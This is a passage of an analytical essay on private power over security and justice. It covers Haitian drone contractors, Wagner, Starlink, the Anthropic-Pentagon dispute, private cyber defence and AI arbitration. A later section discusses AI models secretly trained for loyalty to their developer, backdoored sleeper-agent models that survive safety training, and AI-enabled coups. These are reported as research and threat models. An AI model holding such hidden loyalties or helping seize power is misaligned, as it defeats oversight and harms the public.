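The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called the strikes disproportionate and likely unlawful. In February 2026 the UN office in Haiti said it had seen no sign that anyone was investigating the deaths and injuries. The Task Force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police. The US State Department licensed Vectus to export its services, but a White House official told Reuters that Washington was not supervising the contract (*Trump ally Erik Prince plans to keep personnel in Haiti*, 2025). Ackerson, in *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*, argues that Haiti remains legally responsible for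 what the contractors do under its authority. Victims can therefore hold the state responsible in law, but this doesn't ensure that the government will investigate.

### Who holds the streets

For the first year, the drones weakened the gangs without displacing them. The UN Panel of Experts on Haiti found that by March 2026 strikes and other operations had slowed the gangs' advance in the capital, but security forces had not fully retaken any gang-controlled territory. Many members of the weakened gangs joined others. Gang leaders moved constantly, dug underground shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians. Prince had aimed to make the road from Port-au-Prince to the northern city of Cap-Haïtien safe within about a year, but gangs still controlled it with checkpoints eighteen months after the campaign began.

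Security in the capital improved later in 2026. In September the UN credited security operations with helping to halt the gangs' expansion there and clear some areas, including parts of downtown. El Salvador's troops began arriving at the end of October and soon numbered about 2,500. On 2 December, Il Post reported that drone strikes had slowed because gangs had left some central districts where strikes had been most frequent. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told the newspaper that drones had helped police capture a strategic checkpoint in the hills near Kenscoff, south of the capital, but that police and soldiers were too few to hold the districts they had recently taken.

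The next day, ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026) described how Haitian police and coast guards, Salvadoran troops and Vectus jointly attacked Carrefour, a gang stronghold in the south-west of the capital, and recovered a power plant and the coast guard headquarters. The police station in Carrefour had been without officers for more than three years. ABC News' *Haitians dare to dream of new life as forces sharpen attacks* (2026) reported that clean-up crews were at work in downtown Port-au-Prince and residents were returning to inspect their ruined homes.

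The timing suggests that drones could make a district dangerous for gangs, but retaking it required many more people on the ground. The effect of the drones is hard to isolate because, during the same period, the police gained recruits and equipment, vigilantes joined the fighting, and some gangs fought one another.

Gangs, not Vectus, broke the Haitian state's monopoly on force. An expert told ABC News that the gang leader in Carrefour had "a very strong system of internal governance". Some gangs have paid for funerals and for the medical care of residents injured in security operations. Vectus fights on the government's side, so its effect on the state's monopoly depends on whether the government could do without it. Ackerson says the contractors have trained Haitian police to attack with drones, which should make the company easier to replace if the police can also get drones and explosives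 themselves.

### The customs contract

In August 2025 Prince told Reuters that Vectus had a ten-year deal to fight the gangs and then help restore tax collection at the Dominican border. A Haitian official told the Miami Herald that no contract had been signed. The deal turned out to be two agreements, and the ten-year term was in the one on customs. Also that August, *Details Revealed on Erik Prince’s Proposed Customs and Border Modernization Contract* (Alphonse, 2025) described a draft customs contract with Evergreen Trading System Limited, a company that Fondasyon Je Klere links to Vectus.

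Haiti and the companies reportedly signed the customs contract in January 2026. The country's audit court approved it the next month (Alphonse, 2026, *$500 Million Border Security Contract Receives Court of Auditors’ Approval*). By 1 December, Evergreen had started test operations at official crossings and patrols at illegal ones, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Contrat pour sécuriser la frontière* (2026).

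Haiti once collected about half of its tax revenue at the border, but the state now controls only four of the 110 crossings, according to the police chief. Under the terms published by Fondasyon Je Klere, the contractors receive 3 percent of the value of recorded imports. They also receive 20 percent of customs revenue above $458 million a year for the first three years, and 15 percent after that. If annual revenue rose to $558 million in the first three years, this bonus would be $20 million a year. The import fee would add $30 million for every billion dollars of imports, even if revenue did not rise. Blaise had not independently verified these terms, but Ackerson gives the same percentages.

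Ackerson distinguishes the power to tax, which a state cannot transfer, from the work of collecting taxes, which it can hire out. Private firms have helped modernize customs in Bolivia, Mozambique and Uganda. Haiti still sets the tariff rates and owns the revenue, so formally the contractors only provide a service.

The link to a military company is unusual. The East India Company became a ruler in Bengal by having both soldiers and tax collectors. Evergreen has nothing like that authority, but a contractor that patrols the border and helps record the goods may know more about the revenue than the finance ministry does. Its bills would then be hard to check, and dismissing it could interrupt the income that pays the police.

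### Wagner's mutiny and its end in Mali

Wagner, a Russian company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, was far larger than Vectus and for one day openly defied the state that had armed it. Mali's military government brought in Wagner fighters in late 2021, reportedly for about $10 million a month. UN human rights investigators concluded that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022. French troops left Mali that August.

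In June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts that would put them under its control. Prigozhin refused, and on 23 and 24 June Wagner fighters seized the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft. Prigozhin called off the march within a day, after the president of Belarus helped broker a deal. President Vladimir Putin then said that the Russian state had fully financed Wagner, including about 86 billion roubles (roughly a billion dollars) in pay and bonuses over the previous year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

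Russia's defence ministry took over much of Wagner's African business through a new force, Africa Corps. The change was slow in Mali, where Wagner helped the army capture the northern rebel stronghold of Kidal in November 2023, then lost dozens of fighters in a battle near Tinzaouaten in July 2024. Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving the country. Africa Corps stayed, with many former Wagner men in its ranks, but it did not bring the country under control either. That autumn, jihadists blocked fuel convoys to the capital.

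The mutiny shows that a private army can surprise a powerful state, but Wagner could not outlast a state that controlled its pay, ammunition and legal status. Moscow decided who would command the fighters Mali had hired, and Mali's government had little say. A weak state that hires a foreign force may come to depend on the supplier's home government as well as the supplier. Haiti faces a milder form of the same risk, since Vectus needs an American export licence.

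### Do hired soldiers shorten wars?

In a 2013 article, Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski tested how private military companies affected African civil wars between 1990 and 2008. A company paid for as long as the fighting lasts has little incentive to end it, but competition for future contracts might give it more. Among wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, they found that more competition between companies working for the government was associated with shorter wars. Later statistical work found no effect on duration, so the result is weak support for hiring such companies.

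Any study of this kind has trouble separating cause from effect. Governments tend to hire foreign fighters when a war is already going badly, which could make a useful company look harmful. Companies may also turn down contracts in hopeless wars, which would make them look more useful than they are. These wars also came before cheap explosive drones, so even a firm result might not apply to Haiti.

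Hiring a private military company may shorten a war without bringing a lasting peace. In 1995 the government of Sierra Leone hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company, which used a few hundred people to help drive rebels away from the capital and the diamond fields. The rebels signed a peace agreement in November 1996 that required the company to leave, and it did so early the next year. The government still had no army that would obey it, and in May 1997 mutinous soldiers overthrew it and invited the rebels to join them.

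### What autonomy would add

Some drones used in Ukraine are partly autonomous. The pilot chooses a target and software flies the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. A more autonomous weapon would search an area and choose its own targets. In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. These drones can attack without a link to an operator, but the investigators did not establish that they had chosen their targets without human help. The forces included militias, so the case falls between state and non-state use.

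Autonomy would reduce the number of pilots a company like Vectus needs. An attack with twenty drones requires twenty pilots if each can fly only one at a time, but would require two people if each could supervise ten. The owner of an autonomous fleet might also need the cooperation of only a few technicians, whereas Prigozhin needed thousands of armed men to follow him towards Moscow. Concentrating control in so few hands would also make the fleet easier to steal, because anyone who obtained the control codes could turn it against its owner.

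Autonomy would help less with identification, which has been one of the hardest problems in Haiti. Up to half of gang members are children, and some have disguised themselves as police officers or women. Software that attacks anyone carrying a rifle would also hit police officers and vigilantes. A system that recognised individual faces could avoid some of these mistakes, but someone would still have to decide whom to target and on what evidence.

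The gangs could buy the same technology. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that they were using drones widely, so the government's side has had this advantage largely to itself, but that may not last. Haitian authorities have investigated 36 people over an alleged attempt by gang members to acquire drones in the Dominican Republic, and prosecutors had released 23 of them by early 2026. Because the contest function depends on relative effort, gangs with their own drones and far cheaper recruits could win back much of what they have lost.

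## Security that governments rent from technology companies

Vectus has influence in Haiti partly because it has armed people there. A technology company with no armed people can gain influence over a state much stronger than Haiti by supplying something that the state's forces use every day, such as a satellite link or an AI model. If the company refuses a particular use or stops the service, the state has to persuade it, compel it or find a replacement.

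### Why a subscription gives the supplier power

An army that buys a tank can drive it wherever it likes, and the tank will run for a while even if the manufacturer withholds spare parts. A satellite link passes through the supplier's own satellites, so the supplier can switch it off in one region or for one customer. AI models fall somewhere in between. A copy installed on a military network may keep working after a dispute with the supplier, but it soon falls behind because better versions appear every few months.

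A company has little leverage over a government that could switch to a rival within a week, even if the service it supplies is vital. The company also has revenue to lose, and it operates under the laws of some state, which may be the customer.

The lawyer David Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, attributes this dependence to technology, data and talent moving out of government. In the twentieth century, governments did much to develop microelectronics, radar, satellite navigation and the internet. Companies now often lead in cloud computing, advanced chips, biometrics and autonomous systems. The commercial market offers far more personal data than US intelligence agencies could lawfully collect by other means, and companies employ leading experts even in signals intelligence. Kris adds that states probably still lead in cryptography. That has looked less certain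 since The New York Times reported in December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

A company that controls a technology still needs a reason to refuse a government's business. Kris points out that a traditional arms maker sells mainly to its own government and approved foreign armies, so it rarely argues with them. Microsoft and Amazon earn most of their money from other customers, so they can risk an argument with a government. A company that runs a service every day also finds it harder to deny responsibility for what the customer does with it. Governments also regulate technology companies less heavily than they once regulated AT&T, the American telephone monopoly.

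Kris describes two opposing trends. Technology companies increasingly limit what states can do, as when Microsoft blocked Israeli surveillance in Gaza. States respond by trying to dominate the companies through contracts, investigations, shareholdings and threats. Kris sees no reason to expect these trends to cancel out. Because the same companies run much of civilian life, a government that forces them to comply also gains influence over news, science and markets.

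The essay relies on examples and doesn't measure how often companies win. One example is Google's 2018 decision not to keep helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google later reversed that decision.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for help, and Musk replied within hours that the service was active. Ukrainian units came to rely on it to share drone video, direct artillery and talk to headquarters. The service began as an emergency favour, and Musk made some of the early decisions about coverage personally.

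In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, lost their connection. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage there. Musk replied that coverage near Crimea had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

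A Reuters investigation in July 2025 reported a more serious intervention. It said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region. Soldiers and drones lost their connections, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, a private supplier withdrew a working service during a battle. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav that November, so the reported cut delayed the town's recapture but did not prevent it.

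Governments later gained more say over Starlink's use in Ukraine. SpaceX told the Pentagon in 2022 that it could not keep paying for the service there indefinitely, and in June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract for it. Russian troops had meanwhile obtained terminals and mounted some on drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry, by then under Fedorov, introduced a list of approved terminals. Ukraine decided which terminals to approve but depended on SpaceX to block the others. The block disrupted Russian communications at the front.

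The United States can also affect the supply. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing for a deal on minerals. Musk denied the report. Ukraine could not easily have switched providers, because in April 2025 its users had about 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than a thousand from Eutelsat, the main European alternative.

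Through SpaceX, Musk could make a Ukrainian military operation harder or impossible, but he could not collect taxes, choose the government or order troops to attack.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military was already using Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems when a dispute over contract terms began. According to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

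Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, according to an NPR report preserved in *NPR Expands Context on Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* by Stealth Edit Watch, which tracks changes to news stories. The immediate dispute was therefore about who sets the rules for using AI.

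Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the new terms. The government threatened both to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, and to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. The threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was indispensable and the other that it was dangerous. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth posted an order, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". That order went far beyond cancelling a contract worth at most $200 million. Anthropic says that being designated a supply chain risk cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

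#### How long the replacement took

The Pentagon could not quickly stop using Anthropic's Claude. On 6 March 2026, it ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the military was using those products in operations in Iran and would need more than a month just to start moving to a replacement. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

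The best-funded military in the world needed more than six months to replace one AI supplier, even with close competitors ready to step in. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He also said that some users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less satisfied, and said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, partly because the government systems did not allow AI agents.

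#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the challenges went to different courts. The California case concerned a law on the risk that an adversary may sabotage a product. The case in Washington, D.C., concerned a 2018 law that covers manipulation by any person, so it is easier to apply to an American company with no foreign ties.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, as well as Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had retaliated against a critic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, quotes Lin's observation that the Pentagon kept pursuing work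 with Anthropic after the designation, which hardly suggested that it really feared sabotage. But Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The appeals court in Washington gave the government more latitude. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk that restricted AI models could shut down during an operation. *Federal court says US government can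 label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorized.

Anthropic had told the California court that it could not switch off or alter a copy of Claude already running on a classified network. If that was true, the danger lay mostly in future versions, which the department could test before installing. But tests can miss a deliberately hidden behaviour, so the majority's concern had some basis.

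Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders can't plan around. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its payroll department, as Hegseth's original order did.

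In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes its warning that other American firms could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

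As things stood, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other business. Neither side could force the other to deal on its terms. Anthropic had kept its two prohibitions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The government remained free to act as it chose, though it faced a long migration away from Claude.

### Private cyber defence

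Companies write most of the software that governments use, so they often have to fix its flaws. Kris reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon see more of what happens online than some government agencies do, and are routinely the first to find threats and identify who is behind them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided against a general release. Instead, it offered access through Project Glasswing to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Members use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in widely shared code before attackers discover them.

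Anthropic therefore decided who could defend themselves first, which looks like a public policy decision. A hospital outside the project benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it can't use the model to check its own patient database. Keeping the list short makes sense because each new user is another possible leak. The members' advantage may also be brief. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) measured how far models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones in October. Attackers may soon have comparable tools, which would leave organisations outside the project only a few months to benefit from the members' repairs.

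In August 2025, Google announced a unit to disrupt hackers' operations instead of only reporting them. Kris notes that Google described the unit as defensive, while the government promises in its cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. The unit has to stay within the law. In January 2026, for instance, Google acted against IPIDEA, a network that routed other people's traffic through millions of household devices. Google used legal action to take down domains that controlled the devices and made Android phones remove apps containing the network's code.

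American law lets private defenders do a lot on their own systems, including blocking traffic, setting traps for intruders, deleting malicious accounts and sharing evidence with the police. But they may not break into the attacker's server, even to recover or delete stolen files, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access and has no exception for self-defence. Members of Congress proposed a limited exception in 2017 and 2019, but neither bill passed. One worry was that attackers usually work through hijacked machines, so a company that retaliated might damage a hospital's computer or provoke a foreign government.

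When a company needs to seize someone else's equipment, it asks a court, as Microsoft has done against networks of infected computers since 2010. Private firms do much of the detection and repair, but in these cases they depend on the state for the power to compel, much as arbitrators do. AI makes both lawful defence and illegal counterattacks cheaper, so pressure to relax the ban on counterattacks may grow.

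### Could a company with a short lead overpower a government?

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that this dependence could become far more dangerous. She expects governments to need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Governments can currently choose among several suppliers of similar quality. If one company pulled far ahead, its rivals' systems might be useless against its own, and a government might have to rely on that company's AI, such as Claude, for protection against the same AI.

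Cotra describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the police and armed forces buy the leading company's AI because nothing else works, and the company becomes indispensable. In the second, the company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Both require AI to speed up AI research dramatically, so that a small lead grows. The first is most dangerous if the AI is loyal to the company, and the second requires weapons that the company can build before anyone stops it.

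**AI-driven research.** The evidence for this premise has strengthened during 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The share of work Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster research progressed. Experiments need chips, and Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A chip shortage could slow the feedback loop even if AI researchers cost almost nothing.

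One AI company's lead over another could widen if AI speeds up research. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and AI makes research ten times faster once a company reaches a certain level. The leader would make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress in the three months before its rival reached that level, so its lead in capability would become ten times as large. A rival that copied the leader's methods or stole its model could catch up sooner.

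Public models show no such break so far. In late October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first, and three weeks later it placed models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google's newest release. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best public closed one. But these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful models internally, and a gap between those models could open without the public seeing it.

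**Loyalty to the company.** No public evidence shows that a leading developer has trained its AI to obey its executives over the law. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. But a company could publish such a document and secretly train its model differently, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that models trained to behave badly when they saw a particular trigger still did so after standard safety training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) asked four teams to find a goal deliberately trained into a model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, did not.

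People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and soldiers or officials who refuse can make a coup fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check by doing their work, which is why hidden loyalty in AI systems matters so much. The report warns about systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the best AI. The person giving the orders could be a chief executive, a president or a general.

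For physical weapons, the weakest premise is that a company could build them in time. The United States spends roughly $900 billion a year on defence, while OpenAI's annual revenue was about $50 billion in late 2026. Even if OpenAI spent all of that on weapons, it would need about 18 times as much fighting power per dollar to match the government. A superhuman designer might design weapons that effective, but the company would still have to obtain explosives and machine tools, test the weapons and manufacture them in quantity, all on territory that the government polices. Drones also can't occupy a district, as Vectus found in Haiti.

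The premise is much stronger for cyber weapons because they don't need a factory. A company could search for flaws in military networks with the computers it already has, and a government that relies on the same company's tools to find those flaws might not notice. Disabling an army's communications would not by itself let the company govern a country, but it could deter the government from acting or give another armed group an opening.

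The evidence makes indispensability the more plausible of Cotra's two outcomes. A company could become indispensable without a private arsenal if its lead were so large that the government couldn't switch suppliers. The Pentagon could replace Claude because ChatGPT and Grok were about as good. If the alternatives had been years behind, Hegseth would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and fighting with much weaker tools.

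Cotra proposes two rules. Companies would have to sell outside customers any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls against secret changes. Outside inspectors would have to check compliance with both rules. The sales rule would keep a company from hoarding an advantage, but it could require companies to sell models that are too dangerous for general release. Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it thought a general release too dangerous, and Axios found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their strongest internal models can be released safely. Selling those models only to vetted customers, including the government, might preserve some of the rule's benefit.

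### Would governments act first?

In a comment on Cotra's essay, the writer Linch argues that partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering a state. The executive branch might then control which models developers release and what goals they train into them. Nationalization has precedents in the United States, which took over its railways in 1917 and its telephone network in 1918 and returned both within a few years.

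The US government has also become more willing to own parts of companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gives it money and influence more than control. The "golden share" it received when Nippon Steel bought US Steel that June gives it more power, including a veto over moving the headquarters abroad. Both deals could serve as precedents for similar deals with companies that build leading AI models, though neither Intel nor US Steel does so.

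Procurement terms are a milder form of control. The Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, have adopted policies that require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Britain asks for "through-life support", so that a supplier can't abandon a system the armed forces still need. Kris also suggests buying from several suppliers, paying for alternatives when one company dominates a critical capability, and, in extreme cases, regulating that company like a public utility.

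These terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government. A developer that kept its best model for internal use, as one does in Cotra's second outcome, would have no contract to violate. The government would then need powers over the company itself, and would need to know that the model existed. The outside auditors that six companies accepted under the White House Accord in 2026 might help the government learn of such models, depending on what the auditors are allowed to inspect.

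American law also limits seizure. When President Harry Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, within eight weeks the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back. Congress could authorize a takeover, but eight weeks may be a long time in a race where AI does the research. Even if the government seized the computers, the few hundred people who know how to train the next model might not cooperate.

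The reply is strongest while a company's lead is small. The government can then cut power to a data centre, arrest executives or switch to a rival without giving up much. Once its forces depend on the company's AI, the same measures would also hurt the government. Hegseth acted against Anthropic while he could still find replacements, and the switch took over half a year.

An AI-enabled coup would also still be possible under nationalization, but different people could attempt it. A president who chose the goals of the most capable AI would have legal command of the armed forces, which no company has. Kris therefore pairs the limits on suppliers with limits on governments, such as public reporting of side deals with companies and a new right to sue over retaliation. Lin's ruling already gives Anthropic some protection against retaliation, though the government was expected to appeal.

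## Private courts and AI arbitrators

Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to federal court because only a court could overturn the government's orders. Companies in a dispute with each other can often hire a private judge instead, and AI can now draft that judge's decision. AI makes it much cheaper to examine evidence and reach a verdict, but a private court's power to make people take part or obey still comes from a state or from control over something the loser needs, such as a marketplace account.

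### Consent, evidence, decision and enforcement

Parties usually consent to arbitration through a clause in a contract they signed before anything went wrong. A builder and a property developer may have negotiated the clause, whereas a consumer has usually just ticked a box. American courts uphold both kinds of clause under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, and if one side sues anyway, the court can send the case to arbitration. Without a court to enforce the clause, anyone who expected to lose could withdraw.

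The largest savings from AI are in reviewing evidence and deciding cases. Software can read ten thousand emails, build a timeline and compare it with the contract, work that would take junior lawyers weeks. It helps less when someone refuses to hand over the crucial document. An American arbitrator can summon a witness, but only a court can punish one who doesn't appear. AI also makes it easier to fake an invoice or a recording, so some of the savings will be spent on checking whether evidence is genuine.

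Lower costs could bring many new disputes to private courts, although someone would still have to enforce the rulings. Few people would spend $5,000 on arbitration to recover $2,000, but many would spend $200. This supports Hammond's forecast that AI will make private contracts practical in more areas of life, though overloaded public courts could use the same tools.

### How reputation can replace a bailiff

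A private court can sometimes work without the state if the people who use it value their future trade. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how this could have worked at the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants came from distant towns, and a judge at the fairs could not seize the goods of one who had already gone home.

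In the model, two merchants who have never met consider a deal. Each earns 1 if both are honest. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If merchants knew nothing about one another's past, everyone would cheat. So each merchant first pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment, and refuses to trade if so. A merchant who is cheated can complain to the judge, who awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the refusal and nobody trades with that merchant again.

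Merchants have a selfish reason to check the record, because the judge hears complaints only from merchants who checked it. The damages have to be high enough to deter cheating and make a complaint worthwhile, but low enough that the loser would rather pay than leave the trade. These conditions can hold even when cheating is very profitable. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, a check costs a third of the profit from an honest deal, and half the value of any payment is lost in the transfer. The system still works if merchants value each period's income at least 90 percent as much as the previous period's.

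A simpler version ignores the fees and adds a probability q that cheating leads to exclusion. Let v be the value of honest trade per period and δ the weight that a trader gives to each period relative to the one before. Future trade is then worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if:

gain from cheating < q × δv/(1 − δ)

Suppose v is 10 and δ is 0.9, so that future trade is worth 90. A trader who can gain 50 by cheating will cheat if q is 0.3, because the expected loss is only 27. If q is 0.9, the expected loss is 81 and the trader does better by staying honest. The two choices are equally profitable when q is about 0.56. A trader who could gain 100 would cheat even if exclusion were certain.

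AI could raise q by searching the records of many marketplaces before every deal and recognising a known cheat behind a new company name. But it also makes false identities and fake reviews easier to produce. If an excluded trader can return under a new name after missing two periods of trade, they lose 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 instead of 90, which is too little to deter cheating for a gain of 50 even if the cheat is always caught. To prevent this, a marketplace has to know who its traders are, and the usual proof of identity is a state-issued document.

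Reputation fails most clearly among strangers who share no market and will never deal with each other again. It also fails when a single theft or fraud is worth more than years of honest business. Burglars don't depend on their victims for business, and excluding an attacker from a marketplace doesn't compensate the person he injured. People who live downwind of a factory never agreed to any judge, and the factory's customers may not care how a private judge rules. Most criminal law, and much of the law on accidents and pollution, therefore falls outside what reputation can enforce.

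Whoever keeps the record can also abuse it. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to damage an honest merchant's reputation unless the merchant pays a bribe. They find that the system can survive some such threats, because a judge with a bad reputation would lose valuable business. That protection is weaker if merchants have nowhere else to trade.

The Champagne fairs are poor evidence for private enforcement. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012) that public institutions enforced contracts there. New York's diamond dealers are a better example. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in 1992 how their club arbitrates disputes between members and can expel those who don't pay. The members are few and deal with one another for decades. Even so, the winner of an arbitration can go to a state court.

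### The AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, offers the best-known AI arbitrator. In November 2025, it opened the tool to two-party construction disputes that need only documents, without a hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to Mayer Brown (2025), both parties must agree to use it.

The software first summarizes what each side has submitted, and the parties can correct any misunderstandings. According to a guide from AAA-ICDR (2025), the software then separates the claims, analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator trained by the association then reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke stresses that no award is made without a human's judgment and signature, and that the tool excludes cases with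 several parties or complicated facts.

The association expects savings of 20 to 25 percent in time and about 35 percent in cost for suitable cases. These are forecasts, not measured results. The association does not appear to have published how many cases the tool has handled or how often human reviewers changed the outcome. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (February 2026) reported that the tool was still limited to documents-only construction disputes.

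Human review probably explains why the expected savings are modest. A reviewer who reads the whole file saves little more than the time it takes to write the award. Trusting the draft saves far more, but then the software has in effect decided the case. The share of drafts that reviewers overturn would help to show whether they read the file or trust the draft.

### How well language models judge

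Recent experiments suggest that language models apply clear legal rules more consistently than human judges do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026, first posted in January 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. The judges leaned towards the sympathetic defendant and gave precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed precedent whichever defendant it was given, much as law students had done, and instructions to decide like a federal judge did not make it do so.

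A war crimes appeal is not typical work for a judge, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 to repeat another experiment that involved a more ordinary case. A driver has crashed and badly injured a friend, who sues. The friend's pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life are worth $750,000 in damages under Nebraska law, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming must use the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both friends lived.

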